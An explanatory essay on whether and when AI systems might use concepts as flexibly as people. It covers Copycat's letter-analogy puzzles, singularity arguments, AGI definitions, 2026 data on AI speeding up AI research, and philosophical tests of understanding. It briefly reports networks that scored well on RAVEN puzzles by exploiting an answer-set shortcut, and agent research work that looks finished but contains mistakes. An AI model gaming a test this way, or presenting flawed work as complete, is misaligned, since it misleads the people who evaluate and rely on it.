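# Will AI systems come to use concepts as flexibly as people do, and when?

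## What does it mean to use concepts flexibly?

A concept is an internal representation that lets a system group different cases together and draw inferences about new ones. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can recognise a bridge unlike any they have seen before and work out what would happen to a car that drove across a raised drawbridge. People also extend the concept beyond physical bridges, as when they talk about the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song, a bridge loan or bridging the gender gap. Listeners usually understand such phrases the first time they hear them. Flexible conceptual understanding is the ability to apply, extend and combine concepts in unfamiliar situations, across many domains, about as well as people do.

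The bridge examples come from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the wish to build this ability into machines to 1955. That year, the proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name, included the aim of making machines "form abstractions and concepts".

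### Abstraction, analogy and transfer

Abstraction means identifying what several cases share while ignoring their surface differences. A child who learned the word "dog" from the family terrier applies it to a Great Dane and to a drawing in a picture book. Readers do something similar with letters. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) reproduces a catalogue page of capital A's in different typefaces, and no single feature, not even a crossbar, reliably identifies them.

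Analogy means seeing that two situations share a structure of relations although their parts differ. In her doctoral dissertation, *Copycat*, Mitchell (1990) describes an airline that held a plane in Pittsburgh for an hour and a half to wait for soft drinks, which were meant to make the 45-minute flight less tedious. The story instantly reminded her of a decorative fountain at the University of Michigan that kept overflowing until the maintenance department installed a large float, like the one in a toilet tank. The float stopped the overflowing but made the fountain look like a huge toilet. The two situations have almost no parts in common, but in both a remedy defeats the purpose of the thing it fixes. Mitchell sees no clear line between being reminded like this and ordinary categorising, because calling a cup a cup also means seeing it as "the same" as other cups at some level.

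Transfer means using what was learned on one kind of task to do better on another. A pianist who takes up the organ starts well ahead of a beginner. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), Mitchell illustrated a lack of transfer with the self-driving cars of the time, which failed in situations only slightly different from their training. A human driver in the same situation draws on analogies with earlier experience.

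A high test score does not prove that a program has any of these abilities. Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, is a three-by-three grid of figures with one blank square, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight candidates. In 2019 a research group generated 70,000 similar puzzles, called RAVEN, to train and test neural networks. College students got about 84% right. A second group then trained a network on the candidate answers without the grid, and it scored about 90%. The puzzle generator had made every wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, so the right answer was the candidate with the most common shape, shading and size. When the second group rebuilt the answer sets to remove this shortcut, some methods that had done well on the original did much worse. Mitchell, who recounts the episode, adds that the networks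 that did well after all this training could not apply their skill to any other task.

### Concepts that bend with context

Mitchell's ideas about what people do differently go back to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and supervised her dissertation. In their view, concepts are fluid, meaning that they have blurred edges and that context changes what counts as the same thing.

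Hofstadter liked to ask who the First Lady of Great Britain was. "First Lady" usually means the president's wife, and Britain has no president. But while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, a reasonable answer was her husband, Denis. This answer replaces "president" with "prime minister" and "wife" with "husband". Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a replacement a conceptual slippage.

Widening the definition to "spouse of the country's leader" would cover both cases but miss others. Mitchell's dissertation cites Canada, where many people considered Pierre Trudeau's former wife to be First Lady, and Haiti, where for years the title belonged to the ruler's mother. Every amendment to the definition leads to another exception. A wider definition also loses the sense that Denis Thatcher is an odd sort of First Lady, which people use to judge how good an analogy is. The argument works well against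 fixed definitions, but it does less to show that slippage is the only alternative. Mitchell allows that the linguist George Lakoff's account, in which one concept combines several overlapping models, might handle the First Lady too.

### The puzzle of xyz

To study slippage on its own, Hofstadter devised puzzles about strings of letters. Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, compared this miniature world to the physicist's ideal gas, which never occurs in nature but shows the main properties of gases without the complications. Almost all that matters in the puzzles is the order of the alphabet, the position of letters in a string, sameness and small numbers. In a later chapter with the same main title, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) explain that the relation "successor", meaning the next letter of the alphabet, stands in for real-world relations such as "parent of" or "neighbour of".

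If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? Almost everyone answers *ijl*, reading the change as "replace the last letter by its successor". The rule "replace the last letter by *d*" fits the change just as well, but hardly anybody likes the answer it gives, *ijd*. For *iijjkk*, applying the successor rule literally gives *iijjkl*, but most people prefer *iijjll*, which extends the concept "letter" to "group of letters".

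The rule can't be applied directly to *xyz*, because it calls for the successor of *z*, and *z* has none. Most people wrap around to the start of the alphabet and answer *xya*. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out by stipulating that the alphabet is not a circle, because they wanted to study what happens when a rule fails. Some people then answer *xyd*, others *xyy*, and others drop the *z* and answer *xy*.

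A more interesting answer comes from noticing that *abc* is at the start of the alphabet and *xyz* is at the end, so *a* corresponds to *z*. Since *a* is the first letter of its string and *z* is the last letter of its own, first corresponds to last, and so *c*, the last letter of *abc*, corresponds to *x*, the first letter of *xyz*. Successor also corresponds to predecessor, because going from *a* to *c* moves forward through the alphabet and going from *z* to *x* moves backward. With both changes, the old rule becomes "replace the first letter by its predecessor". The predecessor of *x* is *w*, so the answer is *wyz*.

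The two swaps belong together, as the results of making only one of them show.

| Swaps made | Rule for *xyz* | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replace the last letter by its successor | None, since *z* has no successor |
| "Last" to "first" | Replace the first letter by its successor | *yyz* |
| "Successor" to "predecessor" | Replace the last letter by its predecessor | *xyy* |
| Both | Replace the first letter by its predecessor | *wyz* |

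Mitchell argues for *wyz* on the grounds that many people regard it as a genuine insight, whether or not they thought of it themselves. Logic does not make it correct, so the puzzle tests for a taste in analogies that people largely share. That is a more demanding test than matching the typical answer.

Using concepts flexibly also means knowing when not to let them slip. The double swap would turn *ijk* into *hjk*, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call downright bizarre, because nothing about *ijk* suggests reading it backwards. They compare slippage to an earthquake, which happens only when enough pressure has built up underground. Outside of jokes, people rarely let a concept slip without similar pressure from the situation.

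### How Copycat found its answers

Hofstadter and Mitchell built the program Copycat in the 1980s to solve these puzzles the way they thought people do. Its long-term memory, the Slipnet, is a network of roughly 60 linked concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Every concept has an activation level, a number that represents its current relevance. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and fades with time. Every link has a length, and the shorter the link, the more easily Copycat can substitute one concept for the other.

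These lengths change while the program runs. The link between "successor" and "predecessor" and the link between "leftmost" and "rightmost" are both labeled "opposite". "Opposite" is itself a concept in the network, and when it becomes active, all the links with that label shrink. One reversal therefore makes the other more likely, and solving *xyz* requires both. The designers also gave each concept a fixed depth, greater for "opposite" than for a letter. Deeper concepts stay active longer and are less likely to slip.

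The program reads a puzzle using codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job on the letters in a shared work area. One codelet checks whether there is any reason to build a structure, such as a link between two neighbouring letters. If there is, a second estimates how strong the link would be, and a third tries to build it, which may require removing a rival structure. The program draws codelets from a pool at random, with better odds for the more urgent ones, rather than having a central routine direct them. Promising readings therefore advance faster, while unlikely ones keep a small chance.

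A number called temperature controls how random the choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as the structures in the work area become more numerous and more consistent with one another. If one letter merits twice as much attention as another, codelets pick it about twice as often at a medium temperature, almost equally often at a very high temperature, and far more than twice as often at a very low one.

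*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) describes one run of the program on *xyz*. Codelets link neighbouring letters and match *c* with *z*, since both come last in their strings. They then group *abc* and *xyz* as rising sequences and match every letter, and the temperature drops almost to zero. The program tries to apply its rule but cannot, because *z* has no successor. This failure raises the temperature back to 100, which makes existing structures easy to break, and strongly activates the concept *z*. Activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet", neither of which had mattered until then. A codelet now proposes a match between *a* and *z*. Other codelets then regroup *xyz* from right to left as a falling sequence, the temperature falls again, and the program translates its rule and produces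 *wyz*.

Runs like this were rare. Usually the match between *a* and *z* never formed or soon broke, and the 1989 version more often produced *xyd*, *yyz* or an unchanged *xyz*. Mitchell gives counts for a different puzzle, in which *abc* again becomes *abd* and *mrrjjj* must be changed in the same way. In 1,000 runs, Copycat produced *mrrkkk* 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. The rarer answer treats the lengths of the groups (one, two, three) as the sequence and raises the last to four. Its average final temperature was 21, compared with 43 for the common answer. Lower temperature reflects a more coherent reading, so by the program's own measure the subtler answer was better, and many people agree. Some of the credit belongs to the designers, who assigned the depths according to their own sense of which concepts matter in good analogies.

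Other researchers thought that analogy did not require constantly going back and forth between reading a situation and matching it to another. Their program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, starts from two situations that someone has already written out as logical statements, such as planets revolving around the sun and electrons around a nucleus, and looks for the best match between their relations. Hofstadter's group objected that reading and matching cannot be separated, while Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended separating them. Mitchell illustrates the difficulty with Joe Biden's description of himself as a bridge to a future generation of leaders. To match him with the Golden Gate Bridge, someone must first decide whether "bridge" is an object, an attribute or a relation, and people change that decision as the comparison develops.

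A similar complaint applies to Copycat, since its designers chose all of its concepts and linked them by hand. The program could stretch these concepts but could not form new ones. It kept nothing from one run to the next, so it could not learn from repeated attempts at *xyz*. It could describe only changes that replaced a single letter. It was also given both situations to compare, whereas Mitchell, on hearing about the soft drinks, had to recall the fountain from memory. Related programs applied the same design to objects on a café table and to the styles of typefaces, which are also very small domains. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the group did not know how to scale Copycat up to domains that people care about.

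### Large language models and reasoning models

Most current general AI systems build on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Training gradually adjusts the network's huge number of numerical connections so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. Nobody writes in an entry for "successor" or "bridge", so anything in the network that functions as a concept formed during training. A reasoning model is a large language model further trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. In 2021 Mitchell did not believe that systems like GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, would learn to abstract simply by getting enough data. But these models are much broader than earlier programs. Copycat could attempt only letter strings, and while every program was that narrow, flexible concepts were a research aim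 without a timetable. A single language model can attempt letter strings, tax questions, poems and computer code without being rebuilt, so researchers can compare it with people across many domains, repeat the comparison with each new model, and argue about when the remaining gaps will close. They have since given such models Hofstadter's letter puzzles, and Hofstadter, a doubter for decades, said in 2023 that some of his core beliefs about the limits of AI had collapsed.

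## How does this differ from the superintelligence of the singularity idea?

A machine could use concepts as flexibly as an ordinary adult without being any cleverer than one. A superintelligent machine would be far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines that improve themselves drive change too fast for people to foresee or control. People often confuse these ideas, partly because the best-known argument for a singularity starts with machines of human-level ability and ends with superintelligence.

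### The singularity in its own texts

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought that one would more likely than not exist before 2000.

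Under this definition, the machine is more intelligent than any person from the start. Good discussed a human-level machine only in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no argument for that figure, although most of the later dispute is about the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence.

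Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought speed alone would not produce it. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

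The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolates from the accelerating growth of computing and other technologies. Kurzweil distinguished machines with human-level ability, which he expected by 2029, from the singularity, which he expected in 2045.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this literature into an argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Human-level flexibility in understanding concepts belongs with the first of these, and a machine could have it without ever reaching AI+.

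Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers. If human-level machines become the designers, they speed up along with the computers, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Speed has a physical limit, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near it. A faster mind need not be more flexible, though, as Vinge's example of the dog suggests.

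### Two scales

It helps to rate a system separately on how widely and flexibly it uses concepts and on how far its performance exceeds that of people.

A chess engine is at the top of the second scale within its game and near the bottom of the first. Good noted early that a chess program could look imaginative to observers, and even to its own programmer, because many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row, which by his count gives 1,440 starting positions, so that a program could not win with memorised openings. Today's engines beat the best humans at shuffled chess too, so their skill does not depend on memorised openings. But they cannot use the concept of a sacrifice outside chess, for example to recognise one in a parent who gives up a career for a sick child.

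A ten-year-old who has just learned the rules is far up the first scale and low on the second. The child will lose every game to that engine and is below expert level in nearly everything else, but can understand what the parent gave up, invent a new rule for a playground game when one player breaks an ankle, and see why a joke about a sacrifice is funny.

The leading models of 2026 are harder to place. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, and they can explain a bridge loan or continue a nursery rhyme without being rebuilt. Yet they falter on work that competent professionals do every week. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AI agents succeed unaided on only a quarter of the tasks that involve writing code for running finished models. This uneven profile, above expert level on some tasks and poor on others that people find easy, is called jaggedness, and a single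 mark on either scale would hide it. Not every failure is evidence of weak concepts, because a long job can also go wrong through poor memory, missing background or carelessness, as it does with people.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Much of the disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from people measuring it in different ways. In the broadest sense, AGI is a machine with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data.

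OpenAI's definition is about results, regardless of how the system achieves them. A company could in principle satisfy it by training a model on a huge number of examples for each job in turn, with little transfer between jobs. It also requires the machine to outperform people, which brings in the second scale. The ARC Prize definition is about learning, and a system could meet it while doing every job worse than a trained professional. The ten-year-old meets the ARC Prize definition but not OpenAI's. The ARC Prize definition is closer to flexible conceptual understanding, although it doesn't specify how few examples count as efficient. Journalists often use a third version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is already partway to superintelligence.

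*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature, answers yes, concluding that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its authors as saying that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". The four are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they spent a year discussing the question, which they trace to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation.

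Chen and colleagues think that doubters often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and no person is flawless or good at everything, let alone far better than the best humans at nearly every task. It would be odd to require any of this of a machine before counting it as generally intelligent.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a critics' response published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that the case for AGI rests largely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of specific abilities under controlled conditions. It says good scores on these tests do not establish generality, which was central to the original idea of AGI. The article also objects that economic definitions such as OpenAI's replaced a question about cognition with one about the labour market.

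Another objection is that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and compare their outputs. The notion of intelligence comes from studying human minds, which nobody designed. Engineers built language models and know that training rewarded them for predicting text, so similar outputs are weaker evidence of similar abilities. This objection has some force, but engineers can know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned, and even a goal as simple as predicting text might produce real concepts.

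The commentary is right that general intelligence does not require exceeding people. That leaves the first scale, where Marcus's complaint is most serious. The networks that solved RAVEN puzzles without looking at the grid scored very well but did not understand the puzzles. To find out whether today's broad models also have flexible concepts, we need tests that rule out such shortcuts and show whether the models still do well in new situations.

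### The step from human level to superintelligence

Chalmers divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises, each with the condition that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

The first premise is that there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can reply that the brain is more than a machine, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

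Another criticism, from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, is that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. That is reasonable in an argument about consequences, but even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether the machines would have concepts in the way people do.

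The second premise is that AI+ will follow soon after AI, which Chalmers conservatively takes to mean within decades. This depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, does not produce geniuses when done better. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, because beyond some point making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Large language models came out of machine learning, which supports the argument on this point. An opponent could still argue that humans are near the highest possible intelligence, or near the limit of what humans can build, but Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution happened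 to stop just below such a limit.

With the third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, the argument arrives at Good's explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. (This assumes that intelligence has a scale on which "a hundredfold" means something.)

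Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection to this premise. A gain of 10% might allow a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%. Each machine would still improve on its maker, as Good said, but no explosion would follow.

Chalmers replies that small differences between designers can have huge effects. Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, yet he helped to invent the computer. Extra speed could also make up for some of the loss. The Turing example shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal once, but the argument needs this to happen about fifty times in a row, even as the easy improvements run out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the issue in terms of growth rates, asking how much more cognitive ability a system gains when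 it uses its existing ability to improve itself. Answering that question requires measurement, because a definition of intelligence can't settle it.

Bottlenecks may also slow self-improvement. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, though he expects energy to last for many generations of machines. In September 2026 OpenAI named two bottlenecks in AI research: computing power, and tasks that are hard to automate and so take up a growing share of researchers' time (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). If a quarter of the work cannot be sped up, doing the rest instantly makes the whole only four times as fast. The standard reply is that better machines will learn to do those tasks too. That may be true, but it assumes the general ability that the argument is supposed to establish.

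Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to take the next step. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did call on the leading AI laboratories to slow down.

The remaining objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but nothing guarantees the same pattern in machines. Chess engines, for example, play chess well but can't do most other mental tasks. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He calls a capacity G self-amplifying if an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. Programming ability may be one such capacity. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G explodes. If, for any level of another capacity H that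 people care about, some level of G is high enough to ensure it, then H explodes too.

The restatement improves on the original by exposing an assumption. If H is the flexible use of concepts, someone has to show that, at least among the machines in question, better programmers also become better at stretching a concept to fit an unfamiliar case. Chalmers considers it a substantive open question whether abilities correlate in this way. He suspects they will correlate enough to make any explosion an interesting one, which is a much weaker claim than that every ability will rise together.

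### What AI now does in AI research

Some of this can now be measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to give the agents.

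The breakdown by type of work is more revealing about correlation.

| Work done by OpenAI's agents | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The communication, analysis and infrastructure figures cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar adds that the agents still have trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. So ability rises unevenly even within a single profession that the developers know well and have strong reasons to automate.

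Ideas matter more to Good's argument than any of these tasks, because a machine that only carries out its designers' plans has not yet taken over the designing. On this point, the report relies on researchers' memories. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, and the staff who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that, two months later, some of the same staff had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still named only ideas that had come from people.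 One interviewee had no confidence that humans would keep their lead for long.

The effect on the pace of progress is easier to see at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there examining internal data. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, used mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in that conclusion, and that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores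 could overstate the real improvement.

In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude did not work entirely on its own in any measured area.

These figures are good evidence that AI speeds up the development of better AI, and they make it harder to dismiss the proportionality thesis as mere speculation. But people are still involved in that work, and a doubling in the rate of progress on benchmarks over one year cannot establish that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. The figures also don't separate better concepts from greater speed, persistence or knowledge. An agent that can monitor a training run all night, for example, is useful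 for reasons that have little to do with analogy.

### Superintelligence without human-like concepts

By definition, a full superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, including understanding a stretched metaphor, applying an old law to a new invention and seeing why *wyz* is a satisfying answer to *xyz*. A machine that failed at these tasks could be very powerful, but it would not be a full superintelligence. A superintelligence would have to match what people can do with concepts, though its internal workings could be quite different.

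Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would at least have concepts of some kind, because storing meanings is more efficient than storing wordings. If any thought can be worded in a hundred ways, a memory that stored wordings would need 10,000 links (100 times 100) to connect two thoughts, while a memory that stored meanings would need only one. Good concluded that the machine would work with meanings for the same reason the brain does. He also expected an artificial neural network to learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, without its designers having to solve the philosophy of language first. But the most efficient way to group cases depends on the machine's memory and its tasks, so Good's argument doesn't imply that the machine would draw the line between a cup and a bowl, or between a normal First Lady and an odd one, where people draw it.

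An intelligence explosion could also start from a machine without a human's range of abilities. Chalmers notes that the first system might be well below human level overall, so long as it could improve itself or design a better successor. He knew of no clear example but thought the possibility worth noting. A program that excelled at designing neural networks and understood little else would fit the description. Its G would be programming ability. It could lack flexible concepts itself and still build a later system that had them, just as engineers who play chess poorly have built engines that no human can beat.

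## What would show that a machine understands a concept?

Suppose a language model correctly explains why bankers speak of a bridge loan. It may have applied the idea of a temporary crossing to finance, or it may have reproduced one of the many explanations in its training text. The answer alone doesn't show which. People also disagree about whether the difference matters, because they mean different things by "understanding".

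### Abilities and internal models

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, offer a way to sort out such disagreements. (This is the cognitive scientist Huili Chen, not the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary.) They start from the fact that every such claim has the form "system S understands target T". S might be language models in general, one trained model, or a model together with its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools during a test. If a model solves a logic problem only while a person prompts it step by step, S might even be the model and the person together. T also needs to be specific. A system could understand English grammar but not irony, so "it understands language" is too vague to test.

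There are two main kinds of account of what "understands" means. On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it, such as making predictions or working out what would happen if circumstances were different. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal structure, such as a representation whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the thing understood do.

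Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of the distances observed after one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

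If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. But on an ability-based account, performance outside that test can count too. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, EQUATION understands falling objects better despite its lower score.

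On a model-based account, EQUATION also has the better claim to understanding, even if nobody ever asks about 2.5 seconds. It contains the relation between time and distance, by which doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP's numbers contain that relation only implicitly, if at all. But it is hard to say which internal properties should count as understanding, and having them cannot be enough if they don't guide what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded the law but they kept misapplying it.

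Either account can also require that the system have a certain history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the program in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the program understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, is relying on history. A history requirement helps LOOK-UP a little. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to objects falling through air, though that supports only a narrow claim, not an understanding of gravity. EQUATION's origins are unspecified, so history alone cannot rank the two programs.

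Some people also require experience, saying for instance that nobody understands grief without having felt it. This is plausible for grief, but it does not help us decide which of two programs that calculate distances understands distance.

Flexible conceptual understanding is an ability, and handling new cases is central to it, so an ability-based account fits it best. A machine's internal mechanism still matters as evidence, because nobody can test every new case and knowing the mechanism helps predict how the machine will handle the untested ones.

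### Searle's room and Block's table

The philosophers Searle and Block both argued that behaviour is never enough, but for different reasons.

Searle wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story did not say so. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and given a story and some questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He answers by following English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand the story. Searle concluded that a computer running the same instructions does not understand it either.

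A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the instructions and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This does not quite settle the matter, since something inside a person can have properties that the person lacks. His better argument is that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

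Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare the man in the room to LOOK-UP, but Searle's conclusion applies to every program. EQUATION also manipulates symbols by formal rules, so in Searle's view it understands nothing, like an adding machine. He thought a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand anything. If he is right, no test of behaviour could establish understanding in his sense, though tests could still show whether a machine extends its concepts to new cases.

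In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

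Block did not require a machine to process information as humans do. He imagined Martians who write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. Denying them intelligence for that reason, he wrote, would be "crude human chauvinism". So Block's objection applies to look-up tables and similar tricks, while Searle's applies to any program.

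*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of his lookup-table machine, not its processing, reveals that it lacks intelligence. One way to support this is to continue the conversation past an hour, when the table runs out. Block could make the table longer, but it would still run out eventually.

The table is also impossible to build. With only ten possible lines at each of 100 turns, it would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that converses sensibly on any subject has to produce its replies from a vastly smaller store, so it must have captured some regularities in language and in the world. Good behaviour is therefore still evidence of intelligence, even if Block's argument shows that the two are not the same. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) similarly distinguish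 between having excellent evidence for a claim and the claim being true.

### Chollet's formula

Even success on new cases can mislead if the developers saw those cases coming. In 2019 Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, not by the skills it already has. As ARC Prize explains the idea, unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises. In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

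*Intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of: generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

Chollet defines each term by reference to the task's solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the learner could not have got from the best short program for the training examples. It is 0 if the examples give everything away and close to 1 if the learner has to go far beyond them.
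- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the learner had at the start, whether from evolution or from its designers.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies, counting at each step only what the learner does not yet know. A learner that needs the same lesson ten times has it counted ten times, so this term can exceed 1.

The full formula also weights the tasks by their value and averages over different possible courses of training.

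Suppose Ana and a computer program each learn a card game and a board game, and both end up winning nine games out of ten. Ana has played a few rounds of each game, while the program has played millions.

| Learner and game | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, cards | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ana, board game | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Program, cards | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
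| Program, board game | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Ana averages 1.6 and the program 0.2, so by this measure Ana is eight times as intelligent, although they play equally well. The program scores lower because it needed more experience, and because that experience covered so many situations that few new ones were left to generalise to.

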